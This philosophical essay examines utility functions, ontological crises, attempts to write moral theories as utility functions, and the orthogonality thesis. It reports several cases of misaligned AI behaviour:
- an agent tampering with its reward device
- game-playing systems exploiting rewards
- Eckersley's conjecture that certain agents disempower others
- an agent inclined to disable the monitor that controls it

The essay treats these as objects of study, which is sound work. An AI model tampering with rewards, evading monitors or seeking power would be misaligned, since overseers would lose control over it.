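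To have goals about what other people want, an agent needs a model of their preferences. In another version of the grid world, the device that gives reward starts out rewarding rocks, but the user wants diamonds and will correct the device if the agent visits them. The agent can also change the device's settings itself. An agent that wants reward will set the device to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. An agent that wants whatever the user wants will go to the user as soon as possible, provided it trusts the user's correction.

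Everitt and colleagues point out that even this agent might try to learn in undesirable ways, such as by interrogating the user by force. It also needs assumptions about how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and it cannot check those assumptions from experience because it never observes the wishes directly.

Mathematical facts are unusual things to value because no action can change them. An agent that only wanted the googolth digit of pi to be 7 would behave no differently from one that only wanted it to be 3. But an agent that wants to *know* the digit has reason to build computers, and to plan its work it needs to assign probabilities to statements that are necessarily true or necessarily false.

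Some people doubt that an agent could care about every kind of mathematical object. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an online essay, holds that only computable objects exist at the fundamental level. A commenter replies that many mathematicians who study uncomputable objects believe they are studying real things.

The essay is mainly about goals that apply to every possible universe. Its example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. An agent that lives in this grid and wants gliders could extend its goal to other universes. The essay treats each universe as an endless string of zeros and ones, which the agent decodes as the history of a grid. The agent prefers strings in which many cells obey the rules and many of those cells contain gliders. It gives more weight to universes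 that are simpler to describe.

The same commenter questions that weighting, suggesting that simplicity may limit how much a finite agent can care about a universe without determining how much it should care. Another commenter argues that most of the work is recognising high-level things, such as gliders, in a universe's physics. An agent can also face this difficulty in its own universe whenever it learns better physics.

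### When the description of the world changes

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new description of the world may not mention atoms, in which case it can no longer use its old utility function to judge how good anything is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and Jessica Taylor has since used such cases to argue against the orthogonality thesis.

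An agent that cares only about its inputs avoids the problem, because the possible inputs stay the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc still finds such agents unsatisfactory, because their builders care about the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for it. An agent that wants diamonds would not be satisfied by a fake picture of one, but it may have to reconsider what a diamond is when its theory changes.

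De Blanc proposes translating from the new description back to the old one. A function φ maps each new state to the old states that best match it, and the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)), where U gives the utility of each old state. If the match is uncertain, φ gives probabilities and the agent takes the expected utility. De Blanc chooses the φ that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see and what its actions will do.

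In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation that de Blanc's program found matches the new places to the old ones like this:

| New place | Matching old place |
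|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Place 5 gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

Now suppose the goal had been to stand in the old place 3. That place was both third from the left and one step from the right-hand end, but in the longer corridor these are different places. De Blanc's translation gives a utility of 1 to the new place 4 and only about ½ to the new place 3, so the agent would stand one step from the right. Standing third from the left would also be reasonable. The agent knows everything about the corridor, but nothing it knows determines which of the two places it wanted. The preference for place 4 comes from de Blanc's choice to compare the structure of the two models, not from a fact about the corridor. He calls the method ad hoc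 and says it is impractical for large ontologies.

The same question arises for an agent that values diamond. A page called *diamond maximizer* defines diamond as carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, and it counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. But suppose an agent from before nuclear physics treats carbon as a basic kind of thing with no parts. It later learns that most carbon nuclei have six neutrons and that a few, called carbon-14, have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier. The agent must then choose between a plan that produces diamond with 100 ordinary carbon atoms and one that produces diamond with 90 ordinary atoms and 20 of carbon-14. The second plan is better if carbon-14 counts as carbon, by 110 to 100, and worse if it does not, by 90 to 100. The agent's old description of carbon did not distinguish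 the two kinds of atom, so it does not determine which plan is better.

An agent that could not change its ontology might behave much more strangely. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. The agent's simplest explanation for the results of quantum experiments might be that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on our own.

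People face similar questions when they learn what the things they value are made of. The article compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble human brains but have smaller frontal cortexes and no capacity for recursive language. Someone who cares about persons, and has only thought of them as whole human beings, could know all this and still have to decide whether chimpanzees count as persons.

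## Which moral theories can be written as utility functions

An outcome can include the agent's own acts, so a utility function can depend on how many lies the agent tells or promises it breaks, just as it can depend on the number of paperclips. Some philosophers have concluded that they can turn any plausible moral theory into a ranking of outcomes, a procedure they call consequentializing. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore describe much the same method, which is to build into the ranking whatever the theory treats as relevant to right action.

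The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to a religious theory on which acts are right if they accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. In the rewritten theory, the outcome of an act is everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the fact that the agent performed it. The theory ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above outcomes in which the agent breaks one, and an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Murder is wrong on the religious theory because God forbids it, and on the rewritten theory because an alternative had a higher-ranked outcome.

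### One lie to prevent five

Suppose Ann can tell one lie that will stop five other people from telling one lie each. If her utility function subtracts one for every lie that anyone tells, lying scores −1 and refusing scores −5, so she lies. Many people believe she would still be wrong to lie. If the function counts only Ann's own lies, lying scores −1 and refusing scores 0, so she refuses, as they think she should. In the same situation, Bob would need a function that counts only Bob's lies. Philosophers call such a ranking of outcomes agent-relative, because one rule against lying becomes a different utility function for each person.

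Suppose that the five lies would be Ann's own. If she tells the truth about a missed meeting today, she will panic next Tuesday and tell five lies, whereas if she lies today, she won't need to lie again. A utility function that only counts her own lies would therefore favour lying today. But someone who accepts a strict rule against lying would still refuse, because the rule forbids today's lie whatever she may do next week. To match that refusal, the function has to give a lie today more weight than a lie later.

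| Who would tell the five lies | What Ann's function counts | Score if she lies | Score if she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | Everyone's lies | −1 | −5 | Lies |
| Other people | Her own lies | −1 | 0 | Refuses |
| Ann, later | Her own lies | −1 | −5 | Lies |
| Ann, later | Her own lies, with today's counting six times | −6 | −5 | Refuses |

A weight of six on lying now is enough here, but if refusing would lead Ann to tell seven lies later, she scores −6 for lying and −7 for refusing, so she lies. Under an absolute rule, no number of later lies can justify one now, so the difference in weight must be infinite, as Schroeder notes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*.

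Because "today" refers to a different day each day, Ann's ranking changes over time. Suppose she compares telling one lie today with telling five lies next Tuesday. Today, the one lie scores −6 and the five lies score −5. When Tuesday comes, that day's lies count six times, so the one earlier lie scores −1 and the five lies score −30, and her ranking of the same two histories has reversed. She could avoid this with a fixed function that refers to dates. If each day's lies count a thousand times as much as the next day's, and she never tells more than 900 lies in a day, then one lie always outweighs all the lies she could tell on later days. But that function makes a lie on Monday a thousand times worse than the same lie on Tuesday, which hardly anyone believes.

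Consequentializers reply that agents have a special responsibility for their own acts, so Ann ought to prefer five lies by other people to one of her own. This is a reasonable defence of counting only her own lies. It is a weaker defence of giving extra weight to today's lies, because Ann would be just as responsible for her later ones.

### Two theorems about moral theories

Two results suggest that the recipe works for a very wide range of moral theories. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, assume that a moral theory sorts acts into a finite number of categories. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, gives Brutus's options as an example. Murdering Caesar is forbidden and gets 0, imprisoning him is permissible and gets 1, and kindly asking him to resign is better than duty requires and gets 2. According to Peterson, Oddie and Milne proved that if consequences satisfy the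 axioms of expected utility, they can be assigned numbers so that ranking acts by expected utility gives the same order as the moral theory.

Peterson argues that many opponents of consequentialism would reject the assumption that real numbers can represent the value of every consequence. Some people believe that the options in certain moral dilemmas cannot be compared, but any two real numbers can be. And some believe that violating a right is infinitely worse than respecting it, but no real number is infinitely lower than another.

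Peterson's own theorem starts from probabilities. He argues that people can always be mistaken about real acts, so each available act has some probability of being the best one according to a given theory. He then borrows an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who used it for ordinary choices. Suppose a diner is equally likely to choose red or white wine, and equally likely to choose either of the two bottles of each colour. The axiom implies that each bottle has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, whether the diner chooses a colour first or picks from all four bottles at once. If the probabilities of acts being best obey this axiom, there is a utility function u such that, for any set of available acts A,

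P(f is best in A) = u(f) / (the sum of u(g) for every act g in A).

Someone who is 99% sure they promised to return a library book today might be 99% sure that returning it is the right act. Returning the book then has 99 times the utility of keeping it.

The theorem handles dilemmas and absolute prohibitions by turning them into probabilities above 0 and below 1, but these numbers measure confidence rather than moral importance. A person could be 99% sure that a killing would be wrong and equally sure that keeping a library book past its due date would be wrong, and the ratio of utilities would be the same in both cases. The numbers therefore leave out the view that murder is infinitely worse than returning a library book late.

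### Theories that resist the recipe

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories cannot be consequentialized. He requires one complete ranking of possible worlds that is the same for every agent and in every situation, with an act being right exactly when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative. He proves that a theory has such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

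- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same options, the same options are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every situation includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is not right in any other situation where x is available.

The proof builds the ranking from choices between two worlds. World x ranks at least as high as world y if choosing x is right when they are the only options. The absence of dilemmas makes the ranking complete, and adding dominance makes it transitive.

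The rule against lying violates agent neutrality. Suppose that only Ann lies in one world and only Bob lies in another. Each ought to choose the world where the other lies, so no shared ranking fits both. Consequentializers can give each person a separate ranking. Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. This objection is fair if the aim is to show that the rule is a form of consequentialism, but it matters less for the range of possible values, since Ann's utility function only has to guide Ann.

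Theories with absolute prohibitions can create dilemmas. If violating rights is always wrong, and Ann has to violate either her brother's rights or her sister's, everything she can do is wrong. But a utility function gives at least one option in any finite set the highest score. Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway. Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which A is above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option has a better alternative. No utility function can represent this ranking.

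Peterson also suggests that the ranking could be incomplete, with some options neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. Brown replies that an option is one of the best if no other option is better, and thinks a consequentialist has to permit it. For example, someone who promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain can keep the promise with Salisbury Cathedral if no sight is more impressive, even if Stonehenge is not comparable with it.

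Dominance fails for theories on which agents only have to do well enough. In Brown's example, an act is right if total well-being would be at least 80% of the highest available total. When the options are 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When they are 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so both 100 and 80 are right. No complete fixed ranking of the totals gives both results, but an incomplete one does if it places one total above another only when the second is less than 80% of the first. Brown objects that more than one such ranking fits, because worlds with the same total could count either as equally good or as not comparable.

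The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another theory of this kind, on which people may sacrifice their own interests. Someone with a severe headache and one aspirin may take the aspirin or give it to a stranger with a mild headache. Taking it is best overall, and giving it away is best for everyone else. The theory ranks acts in both of these ways and permits an act unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Brown shows that the theory violates dominance.

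A consequentializer could treat "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when 100 was the maximum" as different outcomes. A utility function could then give 1 to permitted choices and 0 to the others. Brown objects that many different rankings would fit equally well, which is also his objection to separate rankings for each person.

### Whether matching verdicts preserve a theory

Some moral theories evaluate an agent's reasons as well as the act. Hurley's *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee. An honest customer also pays. Both do the right thing, but on Aristotle's account only the honest customer acts justly, because acting justly requires the right reasons. Kant makes a similar distinction between a shopkeeper who is honest out of self-interest and one who is honest from duty.

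Hurley argues that the recipe fails whether or not the ranking includes reasons. If the ranking covers only what people do, it rates the gangster and the customer equally and fails to capture Aristotle's verdict on the gangster. If it also covers their reasons, the best outcome is just the right act done for the right reasons, and one has to consult Aristotle to know which act and reasons those are. Hurley concludes that the result is Aristotle's theory restated, rather than a version of consequentialism.

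One could reply that judgements about reasons concern a person's character, not the act. Hurley answers by comparing the case to knowledge. Someone who believes a truth for bad reasons does not know it, and on the traditional account this is a defect in the belief itself.

Whether a moral theory written as a utility function counts as consequentialism matters little for the range of possible values. A history can include an agent's reasons, so a utility function can give a higher score to paying out of fairness than to paying out of fear. It is harder to explain how an agent could pursue that goal, because someone who pays in order to have acted out of fairness seems to be acting for a different reason. The goal is much like that of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

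Two theories can agree about every act but disagree about why acts are right. Dreier thinks that such theories differ only in notation, just as 100°C and 212°F are two ways of writing the same temperature. Schroeder replies with a theory from Robert Nozick, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and allows trade-offs, while the prohibition only divides acts into permitted and forbidden.

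Combining the two parts into one ranking loses information. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, and this is wrong although the results are good. In a combined ranking, the act might come just below the worst permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity. The ranking would not show that the vaccination is wrong despite its good results, while the donation is merely not quite good enough.

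Portmore accepts that theories with the same verdicts can explain them differently, and he argues that the consequentialist explanation is better. Schroeder points out that this is incompatible with Dreier's position, since a theory cannot be more plausible than itself. Critics object that Portmore's approach misexplains why, for example, it is wrong to kill one person to stop a gang from killing five. They think the reason should be the victim's value, not the killer's preference for clean hands. Portmore answers that the victim's value explains why the killer ought to prefer not to kill, and that this preference explains why killing is wrong.

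Other philosophers use the recipe only as a tool. Seth Lazar, for example, uses it to work out what a rule-based theory implies when the results of an act are uncertain. The recipe can serve this purpose if it gives the right verdicts, even if it gives the wrong reasons for them.

The method also works in reverse. A Kantian could reach all of utilitarianism's verdicts by holding that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. The fact that philosophers can rewrite a theory in terms of outcomes is therefore poor evidence that morality is fundamentally about outcomes.

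### When a utility function predicts nothing

If every moral theory were a form of consequentialism, calling a theory consequentialist would convey no information. Brown's three conditions answer this objection as long as consequentialism requires a single fixed ranking. He compares "the good", defined as the one thing that everyone ought to maximise, to phlogiston, which chemists once defined as the substance that burning releases. The statement "burning releases the substance that burning releases" is false, though it sounds trivially true, because no such substance exists. Similarly, a theory with dilemmas implies that there is no one thing that everyone ought to maximise.

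The charge of emptiness is harder to answer for agents. *General purpose intelligence*, an online essay that defends the orthogonality thesis, points out that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions maximises some utility function. For example, one function gives 1 to what the agent did and 0 to everything else. By that standard a rock has values too, because it maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still.

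Suppose someone walking through a town turns left or right at each of 20 junctions. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible routes, and each one maximises the function that gives 1 to that route and 0 to the others. The claim that the walker maximises some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any route. Even if we write down the function after seeing the walk, we can't use it to predict where the walker will go if roadworks close that route, because every other route scores 0.

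Suppose an observer thinks the walker wants to reach the station as quickly as possible. Only a few of the million routes fit that goal, and if a road is closed, the observer can predict the detour. The claim could also be wrong, for instance if the walker passes the station and keeps going. An observer can make predictions by attributing values to an agent when the observer chooses the utility function in advance, many possible behaviours would conflict with it, and it applies to situations the observer has not yet seen.

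The observer also has to decide in advance which differences between outcomes count. If the observer can add details afterwards, such as what else was available or what day it was, any choices can be made to fit a fixed ranking, even those of someone who picks 100 over 80 on one day and 80 over 100 on another. Counting regret as part of an outcome can make the common choices in Allais's example consistent in the same way. This is informative only if the observer can predict when people will feel regret and how strongly.

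A function that assigns 1 to whatever a moral theory permits has a related weakness, because nobody could calculate it without first working out what the theory permits. The function makes predictions if the theory gives definite verdicts, but all of them come from the theory.

### Strict priorities

Some coherent values do not fit into a single real-valued function, such as those of the agent that cared about gold wire only when the volumes of water were equal. Peterson attributes to Nozick the view that imposing even a slight probability of a rights violation on someone violates that person's rights. Suppose a pleasant afternoon has a utility of 11, a slightly less pleasant one has 10, and a murder has −1,000,000. If p is the probability of a murder, the better afternoon is worth the risk when

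11(1 − p) − 1,000,000p > 10,

which is true when p is below about one in a million. Giving murder a lower utility makes the acceptable risk smaller but never reduces it to zero. Someone who would accept no risk of murder for a better afternoon therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition.

A pair of numbers can represent this person's preferences. The first measures expected violations of rights, and the second measures everything else and is used only to break ties. Peterson notes that Melvin Hausner proved a result of this kind in 1954 by dropping continuity and strengthening independence. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a similar rule from assumptions about consistent choices in decision trees. According to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill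 has argued that strict priorities of this sort suit many theories that seem only to rank acts.

Without risk, a single number may be enough. If there are finitely many outcomes, a large enough penalty for murder ranks every outcome with a murder below every outcome without one. Under risk, almost any act slightly changes the probability that someone's rights will be violated. If avoiding violations has strict priority, the second number only breaks ties, and exact ties are so rare that it almost never matters. An agent with these priorities might spend its whole life reducing tiny risks. Ignoring risks below some threshold would solve this, but it would abandon the view that even a slight probability counts.

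### Incomplete preferences

Someone choosing between careers as a surgeon and a cellist may not prefer either. For many people, a slightly higher salary for the surgeon would not decide the matter, though it would if the two careers were equally good to them. No single utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the two careers the same utility, and the better-paid surgeon would then score higher than the cellist.

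Two utility functions can represent the preferences if the person prefers one career to another only when both functions agree:

| Career | Score for security | Score for enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 3 | 1 |
| Surgeon with a higher salary | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Cellist | 1 | 3 |

Both functions rank the better-paid surgeon's job above the worse-paid one, but they rank the cellist's job differently. A person with these preferences could swap the better-paid surgeon's job for the cellist's, later swap that for the worse-paid surgeon's job, and end up with a job they like less than their first. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing the last swap.

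Peterson later built a moral theory around incomplete rankings. According to a review of his book *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory makes rightness depend on several aspects of an act, such as well-being and equality, with no overall ranking that combines them. *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness* (Andrić and Tanyi, 2015) explains that when the aspects conflict, Peterson considers the act right only to some degree.

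### Eckersley's argument from impossibility theorems

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions in the strict sense. His argument draws on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In one theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four attractive conditions turn out to be inconsistent. They can be illustrated with four populations, where any positive number means that a life is worth living:

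| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a huge number of others at 1 |
| C | As many people as in B, all at 2 |
| D | As many people as in B, all at 3 |

B seems at least as good as A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the people added have lives worth living. If the added group is large enough, C seems at least as good as B, because C is equal and almost everyone is better off in it. D is better than C, because everyone is better off in D. But many people also think A, where everyone flourishes, is at least as good as D, where lives are barely worth living. These four judgements form a circle, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy them all.

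Eckersley suggests giving AI systems uncertain objectives instead. One option is an incomplete ranking. He proves that it must leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle undecided, because any three together imply the opposite of the fourth. The other option is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add to at least 1, and at least one of them is ¼ or more. For a circle of n judgements, the bound is 1/n. Learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking.

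A system that cannot decide between options could ask for human supervision or look for an option that is clearly better, though Eckersley admits that no such strategy is ideal. Another response is to reject one of the judgements. *The repugnant conclusion can be avoided with moral intuitions intact* proposes strict priorities, so that no number of barely good lives is better than one excellent life. But a complete ranking with strict priorities cannot satisfy all four judgements. This ranking would put C below B, because C contains no excellent lives.

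Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain of their objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. That condition could often be met. An agent unsure whether to make paperclips or staples would want steel in both cases, so people who might withhold the steel would threaten both objectives.

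Arrhenius's theorem shows that no complete ranking can satisfy all four moral judgements, but an agent could still have a complete ranking that violates some of them. The paperclip maximiser, for example, ranks the four populations by how many paperclips would exist in each.

Value-driven behaviour includes more than any one moral theory permits. A theory might permit at least one act in every situation and forbid some acts that an agent could want to perform. For any such theory, one possible agent cares about doing only what it permits, while others care about things that lead them to do what it forbids. All of them act on what they care about. Even the agent that always complies need not accept the theory's explanation of why forbidden acts are wrong, or believe that anything is right or wrong.

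## Why intelligence does not settle what an agent wants

A utility function can rank almost anything highest. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim about agents that act on such rankings, holding that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". On this view, an agent clever enough to outwit all of humanity could go on wanting something as pointless as paperclips, though many people doubt this. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph where almost every point is a possible agent.

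The thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it allows for designs like the original AIXI, which can have only certain goals, as long as other designs can have the rest. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, criticises a defender of the thesis for wording that suggests the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of motives.

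### Weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky, who edited Arbital's article on the thesis, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that, because making paperclips is a manageable task, there could be an agent that has this goal and is very good at achieving it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that the only difficulty in its thinking is working out how to get a lot of paperclips. The strong form would be false if, for example, the agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they were, and this failure also made it a worse planner.

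The article also mentions an "ultraweak" form, in which a mind that wants paperclips is possible but may be feeble, defective or very unlikely to arise.

Defenders of the thesis accept several exceptions:

- A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, also sets aside goals that would cripple any agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check.
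- An agent with an urgent wish to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. An agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient has a similar problem.
- Nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so Arbital excludes contradictory goals. Armstrong is more permissive. He points out that an agent can have an impossible goal and work on it, as mathematicians have occasionally done when they tried to prove classical logic inconsistent.

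None of these exceptions rules out a goal for being silly or immoral.

Whether intelligence settles an agent's goals depends largely on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at planning, and deliberately avoids the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Someone could define "intelligent" so that no paperclip maximiser qualifies, but as Arbital notes, the definition would not make the machine any less powerful.

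### One planner with two objectives

A machine can be designed to keep its objective separate from everything else. Suppose a planner considers every plan it can think of, uses its model of the world to estimate the probability of each outcome, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility according to a utility function U that the designer supplies. The more accurate its probabilities are and the better it is at finding plans, the more intelligent the planner is.

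Suppose this planner runs a workshop for ten days. The equipment can make 1,000 paperclips or 20 splints a day. The planner could also spend the first four days on an overhaul, which has a three-in-four chance of tripling output for the remaining six. If it then makes paperclips, its expected output is ¾ × 18,000 + ¼ × 6,000 = 15,000. The same calculation for splints gives 300.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected splints |
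|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips for ten days | 10,000 | 0 |
| Make splints for ten days | 0 | 200 |
| Overhaul, then make paperclips | 15,000 | 0 |
| Overhaul, then make splints | 0 | 300 |

Whether U counts paperclips or splints, the planner chooses to do the overhaul first and then make whichever item U counts. The predictions in the table are the same in both cases. A less intelligent version that never thinks of the overhaul would make only 10,000 paperclips or 200 splints. Making it more intelligent improves the result for either objective without changing the objective. Two levels of intelligence and two objectives give four possible agents, each a point on Bostrom's graph.

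The argument assumes that a planner could take its objective as a separate input, and that its skill at predicting and searching would not depend on that input. If both are true, a skilled planner can have any objective that it can evaluate in its model. Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true of such machines, since their builders could replace one utility function with another. The argument establishes the weak form for one type of design. It also gives some support to the strong form, because the paperclip version of the planner is no more complicated than the splint version.

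AIXI is the extreme case of such a planner, but it needs unlimited computing power and cannot rewrite itself. Researchers have described "tiling agents", which can reason about rewriting themselves while keeping the same goal. According to Arbital, the computing time of the best such designs in early 2017 was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a statement of size 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps, so nobody could run one. But like AIXI, these designs accept any utility function. Someone who thinks that every practical AI will value all sentient life would have to believe that researchers can make these designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips.

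Armstrong acknowledges that many agents, including neural networks and humans, have no clearly separate utility function that anyone could replace. Even in the workshop, the separation is not quite complete, because U refers to paperclips as the model describes them. If the planner adopts a very different model, it may face one of de Blanc's ontological crises.

Reinforcement learning provides some evidence about real AI systems. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that developers can train a system to become excellent at maximising more or less any reward function. Such a system can be extremely skilled at something meaningless. For instance, some systems that play video games have found ways to collect points without playing as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely.

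Dung admits several limits. The reward must not be too rare, because a beginner rewarded only for building a complete paperclip factory would never get a reward by trial and error and so would have nothing to learn from. The broad real-world skills of a superintelligence may not be trainable with as wide a variety of reward functions as skill at a video game. The argument also may not extend to systems trained in other ways. Dung treats the reward function as fixing the system's final goal, at least in a loose sense of "goal" that describes patterns of behaviour, which is separate from what trained systems actually come to want.

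### Facts, preferences and a million dollars per paperclip

There are so many possible minds that, for almost any goal, at least one of them probably has it. This supports only the ultraweak form, because it doesn't show how capable that mind is.

Hume offers a more specific reason. He complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and suddenly move to what ought to be the case, without explaining how they got there. A person can find out that the sun is shining by looking out of the window, but to conclude that they ought to go outside, they also need a premise such as that sunshine is good for them. Arbital adapts this into an argument about machines, which goes roughly as follows:

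1. People can answer some factual questions without first deciding what is good.
2. How many paperclips a plan would produce, and which plan would produce the most, are questions of this kind.
3. A paperclip maximiser needs only the answers to such questions in order to act.
4. So its indifference to what is good need not make it worse at planning.

The argument requires only that some facts can be discovered without relying on any "ought". It does not require Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from facts alone. It also doesn't imply that all moral views are equally good, since a machine that never considers what is right isn't disagreeing with anyone about morality.

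Hume's view that reason alone cannot move anyone to act would also support the thesis, but Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those motivating beliefs. Or it might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

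The step from premise 3 to the conclusion has a gap. No real thinker can investigate everything, so it needs priorities to decide which facts are worth finding out. Arbital's answer is that the goal itself provides them. In the workshop, testing the equipment before the overhaul would be worthwhile whether the planner wanted paperclips or splints. A machine without natural curiosity could still do science, though some people expect it to fall behind. If curiosity would lead to more paperclips, a skilled paperclip maximiser could work this out and do the research for that reason.

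Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the gap is much harder to close. He appeals to the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant from an endless number of facts and possible consequences. Animals cope with this problem because evolution gave them many separate built-in values, such as a distaste for bitterness that makes them spit out a berry before it poisons them. Large language models cope, he says, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would have to consider every possible obstacle, including termites, rust and sunspots, and how the remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops the termites but brings more rust. Heylighen concludes that no amount of computing power would be enough, and that the orthogonality thesis does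 not apply to language models.

This is a good objection to any planner that tries to examine everything, as AIXI does, but it is less convincing against a planner that learns shortcuts. An engineer in a paperclip factory ignores sunspots too, and the knowledge that sunspots hardly affect paperclip production is not a moral value. Heylighen would need to show that a machine cannot learn what is relevant without also acquiring final goals that conflict with making paperclips. A system that learns from human writing may tend to acquire such goals, but human writing is only one possible source of shortcuts.

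Arbital's main argument for the strong form is a thought experiment. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty making lots of them. They wouldn't forget to grow food, or refuse to do physics because it was not about paperclips. Arbital argues that if people could plan well for paperclips when paid, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning, and so would be at least as good at making them as people who did it for the money.

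The comparison covers how hard a goal is to achieve, but an agent also has to keep the goal. Anton Geraschenko (2016) made roughly this objection in a comment on the Arbital article. The people in the story are paid to make paperclips, so they keep their normal human motives and need no new final goal. If wanting paperclips for their own sake came with some handicap, the story would not reveal it.

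### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tries to argue from agents that exist only in theory to agents that people could build. Any measurable goal can serve as a reward signal, and the theoretical agent AIXI pursues any reward signal extremely well, so in theory a superintelligent agent can have any measurable goal. AIXI could not exist in our universe. But Armstrong imagines giving a similar super-agent, also physically impossible and with some goal G, the task of designing a physically possible agent that would achieve G. If the super-agent could succeed, then an agent that would achieve G is physically possible.

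Armstrong lists what someone who thinks intelligence rules out some goals would have to believe about at least one goal, G. They would have to believe that no efficient real-world algorithm could have G as its goal, and that no form of training or evolution could produce one. They would also have to believe that a human society would fail to design such an algorithm even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive, and that a society that badly wanted to achieve G would fail to achieve it. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

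These claims are strong, but a critic does not need all of them. The super-agent would find the best physically possible agent with goal G, but the thought experiment does not show how good that agent would be. If every agent that wanted paperclips were slightly impaired, the super-agent would find the least impaired one. A society could also be very good at achieving G for pay without anyone in it wanting G for its own sake. So this step supports the weak form much better than the strong one.

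The second step is that if people can build AI of human-level intelligence, they can give it a very wide range of goals. Human motives already range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and a digital copy of a person's brain would presumably have that person's goals. Armstrong also suggests ways to go beyond human motives, such as a program that combines an intelligent agent that wants only to survive with a simple monitor that erases the agent unless it makes progress towards G. The program as a whole would then pursue G, much as a person with a gun to their head will do almost anything.

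Whether G is then a final goal depends on how we define a goal. Under Armstrong's working definition, a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and the whole program could do that. But the intelligent part would still prefer to disable the monitor, and would be more likely to succeed the more intelligent it was. The method is therefore least reliable for the most intelligent machines, which matter most to the thesis.

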